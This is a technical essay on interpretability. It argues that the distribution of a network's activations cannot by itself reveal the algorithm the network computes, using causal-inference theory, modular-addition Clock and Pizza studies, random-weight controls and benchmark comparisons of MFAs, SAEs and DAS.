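The distribution of a network's hidden activations can leave open even which function the network computes, let alone how it computes it. Suppose x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). With output weights of 1, 2 and 2, the network returns x squared: 0, 1, 4 and 9. With output weights of 1, −2 and 2, it returns 0, 1, 0 and 1, which is 1 when x is odd and 0 when it is even. The neurons have the same values in both networks, so their density is also the same.

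Apollo acknowledges that anyone could solve this small example by looking at the output weights. In the larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function, and write the results into a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. The ten-dimensional subspaces must overlap, and no single row of weights is enough to find the answer. The unused directions may also look meaningful, because each is active on inputs related to some function that the layer computes. A researcher who labels directions by reading the texts that activate them could produce a long list of plausible features and see no sign of a mistake.

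A network can also compute with something that no single activation displays. A chess program can rank moves by applying an explicit rule to the board or by searching many lines of play at once. If it searches, it may consistently favour certain positions because of how the whole search works, without any variable that stores this preference. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls this tacit representation. It argues that researchers should start from a network's functions and work towards its representations, because the functions give the representations their meaning.

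### Sorting the features afterwards

Several commenters on the Apollo post liked its examples but found its title too pessimistic. One proposed that researchers find features first and sort them later by editing each one during a run. If the output changes in the expected way, the network uses the feature, and if nothing changes, the feature probably reflects only the structure of the data. A reliable test wouldn't find the right features on its own, but researchers could use it to compare many methods and keep those whose features pass most often. One author replied that such edits give some evidence of whether a feature has effects, but thought the aim too modest. It is often unclear what the output should be after an edit, and a direction that is merely close to one of the network's real variables will also pass.

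Another commenter defended descriptions at more than one level. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", a researcher can add the effects of the two to recover the effect of "red". People can understand both descriptions, and having both may be an advantage. The post's author replied that the same defence applies equally to the network's raw neurons. They represent every activation without error, and each of the network's linear features is some combination of them, "broken down differently" from the way the network uses it. The task is to work out the right combinations from the later computation. The author argued that anyone who needs that computation to find the features is "pretty much conceding" that studying activations in isolation doesn't work.

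The commenter replied that "red square" is easy to interpret, unlike a neuron, and that knowing which concepts a network represents would be a great advance even without knowing how it arranges them. That seems right for two colours and two shapes. But with twenty two-valued attributes there are more than a million possible objects, and nobody could recover "red" by adding up the effects of half a million entries unless they already suspected that colour was a variable.

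How much the concession matters depends on what a density model is supposed to do. Apollo defines activation space interpretability as explaining the inputs and outputs of layers in isolation, which by definition excludes any method that uses later layers. The reply is therefore decisive against someone who offers p(h) as the explanation. It has much less force against a researcher who takes candidate variables from a density model and then tests them by intervention, because that researcher never claimed that fitting the model was enough. They need to know how often the candidates turn out to be good, and toy examples can't settle that. The author agreed that the post contains no knockdown argument and said this is why its title includes "may be".

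### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem behind these examples comes from Bareinboim and colleagues. They describe a system as a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from some of the others and from random background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. If two models that agree on every probability that passive observation could reveal also had to agree on the effect of every intervention, the level of intervention would collapse into the level of association, and correlations would be enough to establish causes.

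The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse, meaning that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of a collapse. A collapse between association and intervention never happens, because for every model there is another with the same observational probabilities whose interventions have different effects.

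For any system with correlated variables, one can build a second model in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables and none of them affects any other. With suitable functions, the second model reproduces every correlation of the original, but intervening on one variable does not change the rest. In a language model, the text acts as the hidden factor because it sets every activation and the output. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that accurately predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both.

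One variable can affect another even when the two are uncorrelated. Bareinboim and colleagues use a medical example with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, as the background factors. In the first model, patients get the treatment if U₁ is heads and recover if U₂ is heads, so the treatment has no effect. In the second model, patients get the treatment if the coins match and recover if U₁ is heads. Patients with tails on U₁ and heads on U₂ would also recover if treated, but their coins don't match, so they normally aren't treated. In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery has a probability of 1/4. If a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

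*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one family of models with n variables, a fixed-length description can answer all observational questions, but answering all interventional questions takes on the order of n² bits. Even unlimited observational data do not close this gap. The family is a worst case built for the proof, so the figure does not estimate the gap in a trained network.

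Interpretability researchers don't always keep to the distinction. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half suggested a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports. The count is rough because, as they acknowledge, it depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

The theorem applies to someone who has only data from a lower level. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the full structural model can compute every answer at every level. The weights and architecture of a neural network are such a model, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that researchers can measure and change its variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". So the theorem rules out relying on recorded activations alone, but researchers who have the network can still experiment on it.

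*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that in a fully deterministic model, the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals. Rerunning a network without random sampling can therefore answer counterfactual questions as well as interventional ones. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too strong for a single run of a deterministic network. Their doubt is better justified for claims that some component is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, since a successful patch doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

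Even when researchers have the network, a few interventions may not determine its algorithm. Flipping h₁ always reverses the output of Network 2, but it would also reverse the output of a network that simply outputs h₁, so this test can't distinguish the two. With only two entries, an experimenter can try all four states. The middle layer of the larger Llama has 4,096 entries, which would give more than 10¹²⁰⁰ states even if each entry could take only two values. Researchers therefore have to choose a few interventions, and they need some reason to expect that the results will carry over to the rest.

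That reason has to come from assumptions, and with strong enough assumptions even observational data can suffice. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that observational data completely identify any model with linear functions, independent background factors and non-Gaussian noise. Transformers don't meet these conditions. But the result shows that the theorem rules out causal conclusions drawn without assumptions, and researchers do know something about how training shapes a network.

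### Computing on encrypted activations

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses homomorphic encryption to show how badly activations could misrepresent a computation. This cryptographic technique is used to calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. Each step takes encrypted values and produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to exactly what the same step would have produced on the original data.

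A toy version that handles only multiplication shows the principle. To encrypt a sign x, multiply it by a secret random sign r, the key. The product of two encrypted values is

(r₁x₁)(r₂x₂) = (r₁r₂)(x₁x₂)

which is the true product in encrypted form, and anyone with both keys can decrypt it. If every input gets fresh keys, each encrypted value is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Their density is flat and reveals nothing about the data, although the calculation is correct at every step. Full schemes can do this for any combination of additions and multiplications.

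So a system can compute reliably with variables that no simple method could find in its internal states. Lampinen and colleagues don't expect trained networks to be like this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar practical limits push networks towards simpler formats, which are easier to compute with and to learn. They also mention that the representations of different networks often resemble one another, which would be odd if each network used an arbitrary code.

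This is a plausible reason for optimism, but it gives density models only limited support. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility that networks resemble each other only because they all learn the easiest features, and these dominate the activations. A variable can also be easy to decode yet contribute little to the distribution. For example, in their experiments on small trained networks, features with equal roles in the output accounted for very unequal shares of the variance.

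Interventions help only partly, because researchers usually choose which variables to test with PCA, regression or clustering, and these methods may miss a variable that contributes little variance. Every feature they test could have a real effect while an important one goes untested. Choosing candidates with an MFA or a GLP carries the same risk, because training these models also favours high-variance structure.

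### Evidence from the distribution

Taken together, the arguments prove that nobody can infer a network's algorithm from p(h) alone. They don't prove that p(h) is useless as evidence, and Bayes's theorem shows where the line falls. Let D be the measured distribution and let A and B be two candidate algorithms. Then

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(D given A) / P(D given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The ratio in the first bracket is exactly 1 for Networks 1 and 2, because both algorithms predict the same distribution. A researcher who thought Network 1 was three times as likely as Network 2 before fitting a density model should still think so afterwards, even with more activations or a better model.

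Many pairs of algorithms predict different distributions, though. Suppose the recorded states were only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The hidden state would then carry a single bit, so no later step that receives only h could recover both inputs. This would rule out both Network 1 and Network 2 without any intervention. Similarly, if a network that adds hours on a clock had activations arranged in a circle, that would be evidence that it uses angles rather than ordinary subtraction, though it wouldn't show that later layers read the angle.

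The last bracket is the researcher's prior belief, which can draw on knowledge of training. If networks tend to keep the variables they use in simple formats, then a clean cluster or axis in the activations is more likely to be a variable the network uses than a tangled one is. The size of this difference is an empirical question, and neither the theorem nor the encryption example helps answer it.

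Activations also provide information that weights lack. One commenter on the Apollo post imagined a classifier that separates A from B. However well someone understood its weights, they couldn't judge whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were, because the same weights might be safe for one pair of categories and dangerous for another. Identifying A and B requires looking at actual inputs and the activations they produce.

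Finally, p(h) helps show how far to trust an experiment. If the hidden state had been (x₁, x₁), flipping h₁ would have produced (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Neither state occurs on any input, so the flip would no longer have been a fair test.

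## Experiments on networks with known algorithms or random weights

The theoretical arguments don't settle how closely activations correspond to algorithms in trained networks. Researchers can check this in networks small enough to reverse-engineer completely. They can also randomise a network's weights, so that it has no learned algorithm, and test whether their methods still find convincing features.

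The standard small task is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with n = 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all and list every hidden state instead of estimating p(h).

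### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights they had fixed, so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks learned to embed the numbers on circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/n

where k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually has several circles, each with its own k. A density model of these embeddings would describe rings of evenly spaced points in both networks, whatever the later layers do with them.

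Take n = 12 and a single circle with k = 1, so that each step is 30°, and let a = 1 and b = 3. The Clock algorithm adds the angles: 30° + 90° = 120°, which is the position of 4. To do this it has to multiply coordinates, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for 4, 0.87 for the neighbours 3 and 5, and −1 for 10.

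The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies at an angle of 60°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies at 240°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. The network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, as if the disc were cut into slices. Doubling the angle does this, since twice 60° and twice 240° are the same direction, 120°. The resulting scores are

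|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| a, b | Correct answer | Its Clock score | Midpoint | Its Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 from the centre, at 60° | 0.87 |
| 6, 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 from the centre, at 240° | 0.5 |
| 1, 7 | 8 | 1 | The centre | 0 |
| 2, 8 | 10 | 1 | The centre | 0 |

When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so every answer scores zero and the algorithm fails. With n = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. A network compensates for this by using other circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

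Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the score. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The average similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.

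Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. The ratio is low if the score depends mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza algorithm. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Knowing p(h) at one site isn't enough to calculate either measure, since distance irrelevance requires the network's outputs and the other measure requires its response to embeddings that don't correspond to any number.

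They also used PCA to find the circles, then intervened by rebuilding the embeddings from one circle alone and running the network again. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

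PCA alone would have been misleading here. The embeddings of the fixed-attention network contained six circles. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the less accurate three formed early in training to handle the opposite pairs and later lost most of their role. A density model would have to describe all six circles to fit well.

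This is a small success for the proposal to find features first and then sort them by intervention. PCA supplied the candidates, and rerunning the network showed which ones mattered. But the researchers knew the task and had two precise formulas to compare, which nobody has for a language model. The two algorithms also account for only some of the networks, because just 34% of the one-layer networks in the main experiments had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

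### One algorithm or two

If the Clock account is right, the hidden states for one circle should form a ring just after attention, whereas those of a Pizza network should fill a disc. A density model fitted at that site could then distinguish the two. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested this on the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the MLP neurons by the circle they respond to and applied PCA to the inputs of each group. Both networks, including the supposed Clock, had the disc expected of a Pizza network, and two components explained more than 99% of the variance.

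They conclude that the networks compute the same map by different steps. Two angles together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and their sum specifies a point on a circle, so every network that solves the task must map the torus to the circle. For comparison, they trained MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and the first layer of these MLPs kept the whole torus. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

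The similarity held across many networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input each neuron responded to most strongly. They then measured the distance between the resulting distributions, which is zero when two distributions match. The distance was about 0.03 between fixed and ordinary attention, compared with 0.20 between fixed attention and the side-by-side MLPs.

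Their own tables still show a difference between the two attention types, which were 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance and 0.77 apart on gradient symmetricity by the same kind of distance. They call the second a very strong difference, but stress that neither measure separates every pair of networks. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry a term that depends directly on a + b, so attention does perform a weak version of the Clock's multiplication. The gap between association and intervention therefore also appears in networks that nobody designed to show it. Two networks can have almost the same activations on all 3,481 inputs and still respond differently to a small change in an embedding, because the changed embedding is not among those inputs.

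In a companion paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders after division by several smaller numbers can identify it. For n = 12, suppose the answer leaves remainder 1 after division by 3 and remainder 0 after division by 4. The first condition allows 1, 4, 7 and 10, the second allows 0, 4 and 8, and only 4 satisfies both.

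Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up like this. Instead, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and a few circles are enough to single out one number. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with n, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. When they replaced the neurons' responses with fitted sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, separate sine waves for a and b were enough in the first layer, but later layers also needed terms in a + b.

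Part of this dispute is over the word "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and they compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. That use is reasonable, but their central theorem holds for any neuron whose response is a sine wave, so it does little to distinguish between networks that have circles. Zhong and colleagues' account also predicts which pairs will fail when only one circle remains, and the more abstract account doesn't. By Woodward's standard, the Pizza formula therefore explains a fact that the more general description leaves out.

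The conclusion depends on the choice of layer as much as the choice of words. The first layers alone suggest that the side-by-side MLPs run a different algorithm from the transformers, but at the outputs all of these networks approximate a circle. A density model fitted at one site covers only one stage of the change from torus to circle. Having every hidden state doesn't settle the question either, since both sides had them all, along with the weights, and still disagreed.

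### How the Pizza layer doubles an angle

In the Pizza algorithm, the MLP has to turn the midpoint's angle of 60° into the answer's angle of 120°. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and confirmed that it does this, but that didn't show how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the MLP does it in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*.

Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. If the midpoint lies at angle s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's output weights then raise or lower the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc − 2φ). A neuron that prefers 60° therefore gives most support to the answer at 120°. With many neurons whose preferred angles are spread evenly round the circle, the total comes close to an integral over all angles from −π to π:

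∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wc − 2s)

Since 2s is the angle of a + b, this is the Pizza score without the distance factor, up to a constant. The layer integrates numerically, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. In the example with s = 60° and c = 4, the integral is 0.67, and a sum over twelve neurons spaced 30° apart gives 0.72.

In the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons shared four circles and the error was between 3% and 5%. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles. They also derived limits on the error from the weights, without running the network on the inputs. These limits were loose, at 48% to 70% for the main network, but they show that the explanation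 compresses the layer's behaviour rather than listing it.

A neuron's preferred angle is visible in its activations, but the doubled angle that makes the layer work is in its output weights, so a density model of the layer's activations would not capture it.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the Clock formula fitted these networks' complete scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though attention was fixed. Most neurons respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this response helps the correct answer on nearly opposite pairs, where the Pizza algorithm is weak. When they kept only the part of the ReLU that takes an absolute value, the fits reversed to 0.99 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock. A very good fit to the outputs can therefore suggest the wrong algorithm.

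### One function, many sets of activations

Modular addition provides a few cases in which activations and algorithm can be compared. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) asks more generally how much a network's hidden states can vary while its outputs stay the same, and answers this exactly for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes the hidden state h = W₁x and the output W₂h.

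With a single number at each stage, the idea fits in a small table. Suppose that the network should output 6x. Any two weights whose product is 6 will do, and each choice gives a different distribution of h. The last two columns show the expected squared error after adding random noise of variance σ² to the input or to both weights, for inputs with a mean square of one. (The weight column leaves out a σ⁴ term that is the same in every row.)

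| w₁ and w₂ | Hidden state | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | x | 36σ² | 37σ² |
| 2 and 3 | 2x | 36σ² | 13σ² |
| √6 and √6 | 2.45x | 36σ² | 12σ² |

Changing only the second weight changes the function but not the hidden state, as in the earlier example with three ReLU neurons.

In larger networks, hidden activations can vary far more without changing the network's predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. They also added neurons with arbitrary input weights and output weights of zero, which changes the density of the hidden layer but can't change any output.

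Requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. In the table, it leaves only the last row, or the same pair with both signs reversed. In a larger linear network, it fixes how similar the hidden states of any two inputs are, so the data and the task determine the arrangement of hidden states except for a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues couldn't prove this for ReLU networks, but when they expanded trained ones with useless, duplicated or rescaled neurons, weight noise damaged the expanded versions more than the originals.

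This is somewhat encouraging for density models. Common training methods favour small weights, and Braun and colleagues consider their result compatible with that tendency, though they don't show that training reaches the robust solutions in general. If it does, p(h) should reflect the task. Even then, we couldn't always infer the function from p(h), because in the linear case renaming the outputs changes the function but can leave the most robust hidden states unchanged.

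### Variance and importance

A density model may miss a variable that contributes little variance, even if the network's output depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained an MLP to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned to report both perfectly, including on new inputs, and computed both from its last hidden layer by the same kind of linear classification. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%.

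The first principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one. Even single neurons that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. If these activations are divided into two regions, as a very small mixture model would do, splitting them by the easy feature removes over half of the squared error, compared with about a twentieth for the hard feature. A model with more regions could capture both features, but it might use the extra regions to capture other sources of the remaining variance instead of the hard feature.

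Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple features first. It shrank when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature before the easy one. Features that are common in the data have a similar advantage. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, one network might have a hidden unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", while a second network might have units for "at least one" and "both". The first network's units respond the same way whether both switches are on or both are off. The second network's units respond the same way whichever single switch is on. When a network mixes such methods, the feature's variance spreads over many directions.

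The result shows that two features can differ tenfold in variance even when the network uses them in the same way, so a feature's variance is weak evidence of its importance. It doesn't show that density models miss important variables in a language model. The networks were small and their features artificial, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

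### Networks with random weights

Language models have no known algorithm to compare with, but a model with randomised weights can serve as a control. Randomising the weights destroys whatever the network has learned but keeps the architecture and the input text the same. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to SAEs on Pythia, a family of research language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

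They made random versions in three ways. The first was to redraw all the weights from Gaussians with the same mean and variance as the trained matrices. The second was to redraw everything except the embeddings, which they kept as trained, and the third was to use Pythia's initial weights. A further control used the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the input had no consistent meaning.

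Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens for every version and had a language model describe a sample of the features. The language model then used each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature. In the largest Pythia, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, and the scores for the control with meaningless input were close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of trained and random versions about equally well in many settings. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in smaller models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and of transformers trained on chess, in which trained networks scored clearly better.

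Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it mostly stayed low, so a typical feature responded to only one or a few words. Such features are easy to describe accurately, which helps explain the random models' good scores.

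Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, a language model, completely random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

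The comparison with the salmon slightly understates what the classifier finds. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, and the result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. A random network does contain information about its text, because it gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors. The classifier can therefore find real information about sentiment in a network that has never learned anything about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to credit the network with that information.

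Méloux and colleagues propose treating the random network as a null hypothesis. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to randomised copies of it, and counts a finding only if it is stronger than what the copies would produce. When they tried this on probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

Researchers should test a density model in the same way. They would fit it to a trained network and to several randomised copies, with the same texts, the same number of parameters and weights of matching size, and then compare the probing and interpretability scores. For an MFA, they should also check how many regions correspond to single tokens. The added-loss test isn't useful for the randomised copies, because a random language model predicts so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes its loss. A classifier that receives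 only the words would be another useful baseline and would take little compute.

The published comparisons of the GLP and the MFA with SAEs all use trained networks. They show which method isolates concepts best, but not how much of an AUC of 0.87 or an interpretability score of 0.96 comes from the input text. Finding that out would require testing a Llama with randomised weights.

A low score on the random copies would still not prove that the trained network uses what the density model finds. Training can also produce structure that the network barely uses, such as the three nearly idle circles in the modular addition network.

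## Using latent variables for sampling and counterfactual tests

Defenders of density models can argue that p(h) is useful for designing experiments on a network, even if it doesn't contain the network's algorithm. Activation patching requires someone to write a prompt for each state, and two prompts rarely differ in just one respect. With a latent-variable density model, researchers can instead set one latent to any value, hold the others fixed, and generate thousands of activations.

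For the earlier Networks 1 and 2, a perfect density model identifies the four hidden states that occur, and flipping h₁ in those states distinguishes the two networks. Knowing which states occur is more useful in a large network, because almost none of the possible states occur.

### One test from start to finish

In the earlier example, an MFA has a region centred at (4, 1) with an axis of (2, 1), and the recorded activation is (7, 2.5). A counterfactual test on this activation has four steps.

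1. Infer the latents. The activation belongs to this region with a probability of about 96%, and the best estimate of z is 1.36. Centre and axis together account for (6.73, 2.36), which leaves a remainder of (0.27, 0.14).
2. Change one latent. Set z to −1, and keep the region and the remainder.
3. Decode. The new activation is (4, 1) − (2, 1) + (0.27, 0.14) = (2.27, 0.14).
4. Insert the new activation at the same site in the same run, let the remaining layers compute the output, and compare it with the original output.

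The first three steps use the density model to produce a plausible changed state, and the fourth runs the network to find the effect. Because the network computes the output, the measured effect of replacing (7, 2.5) with (2.27, 0.14) is correct even if the density model is poor. But a poor density model may produce a state that never occurs, or change more than the researcher intended. Researchers can also use the density model to judge how large an edit can be while remaining plausible. A value of −1 is ordinary for z, but a value of 10 would put the activation at (24.27, 11.14), where the density is practically zero.

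A researcher who edits z and drops the remainder changes the activation in two ways, and should compare the result with a run that drops the remainder but leaves z unchanged. Hinjos and Urcelay avoid this problem when they edit SAE features by adding back the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction.

Sampling extends the test from one run to an average over many. The researcher fixes one latent, draws the others at random, runs the network on each sample and counts how often each output occurs. If the network answers "Paris" about half the time, 100 samples give the rate to within roughly ten percentage points, and 10,000 samples give it to within roughly one.

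### What makes a latent a causal variable

Almost any large edit changes a network's output, so a change alone is weak evidence. The usual standard is stricter: the output must change as a stated algorithm predicts. This standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The match is correct if setting the variable in the algorithm and setting the matching part of the network always lead to the same output.

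To test a match, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and replaces the matching part of the base run with its value from the source run. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network for logical AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and its hidden state is

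h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is right for all four inputs. Suppose someone proposes that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. With a base of (0, 1) and a source of (1, 1), replacing the base's first variable with the source's should give "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". The proposal fails only because it uses the wrong axes. Rotating the hidden state by −20° makes the two coordinates exactly x₁ and x₂, and every swap then works.

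The wrong proposal fails on only one of the 16 combinations of base and source, so its interchange accuracy for the first variable is 94%. A high accuracy means little without a baseline, since a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher supplies the algorithm, and DAS adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, until swaps have the predicted effects. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. DAS is supervised because it receives the correct output for every swap during training.

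Geiger and colleagues' results show that DAS can reach 100% accuracy for a relation that the model has not yet computed. In one experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a part for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But this part could be divided into one piece for each word, so the model was storing the two words and had not yet worked out the relation between them. In another experiment, a network received two pairs of items and answered yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found a separate part for each comparison, also with 100% accuracy, but these parts could not be divided in this way.

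*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, takes a perfect score on all variables to mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network. This is an ideal, because an experiment tests only a sample of interventions. The score also means less if the map from activations to variables is very flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate causal variables, cautions that non-linear maps are highly expressive. An unrestricted reversible map could relabel each activation individually, and the map rather than the network would then contain the algorithm.

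### MFAs on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for methods that locate causal variables. Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, and a method succeeds if swapping in the counterfactual value of its proposed variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In this test, DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the plain entries of the activation.

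Shafran and colleagues used the benchmark's code to test MFAs on two kinds of variable. The first is facts about a city (its continent, country and language), and the second is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the fourth answer is right in the base question, the second is right in the source question, and the two questions label their answers with different letters. If the source question's pointer replaces the base question's, the network should answer B, the letter of the base question's second answer.

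| Score | PCA | SAE | MFA | Mask on plain entries | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
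| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows and slightly exceeds DAS on continents. This is the strongest published evidence that the parts of a density model can match variables that a language model uses. But DAS leads on multiple choice by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama, so the pointer exists in a form that the MFA mostly fails to isolate.

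The MFA's scores depend on supervision as well as on the density model. The MFA proposes regions and axes without labels, but a mask trained on the benchmark's correct answers then selects which of them to swap. Comparing the MFA with a mask on the activation's plain entries helps separate the two contributions, because that method has similar supervision but no density model. The MFA leads it by 16 points on continents in Gemma and by 2 to 6 points in four other rows, and trails it in three, including both multiple-choice rows. This suggests that the density model usually supplied better candidates than the plain entries for facts about cities, but not for the pointer.

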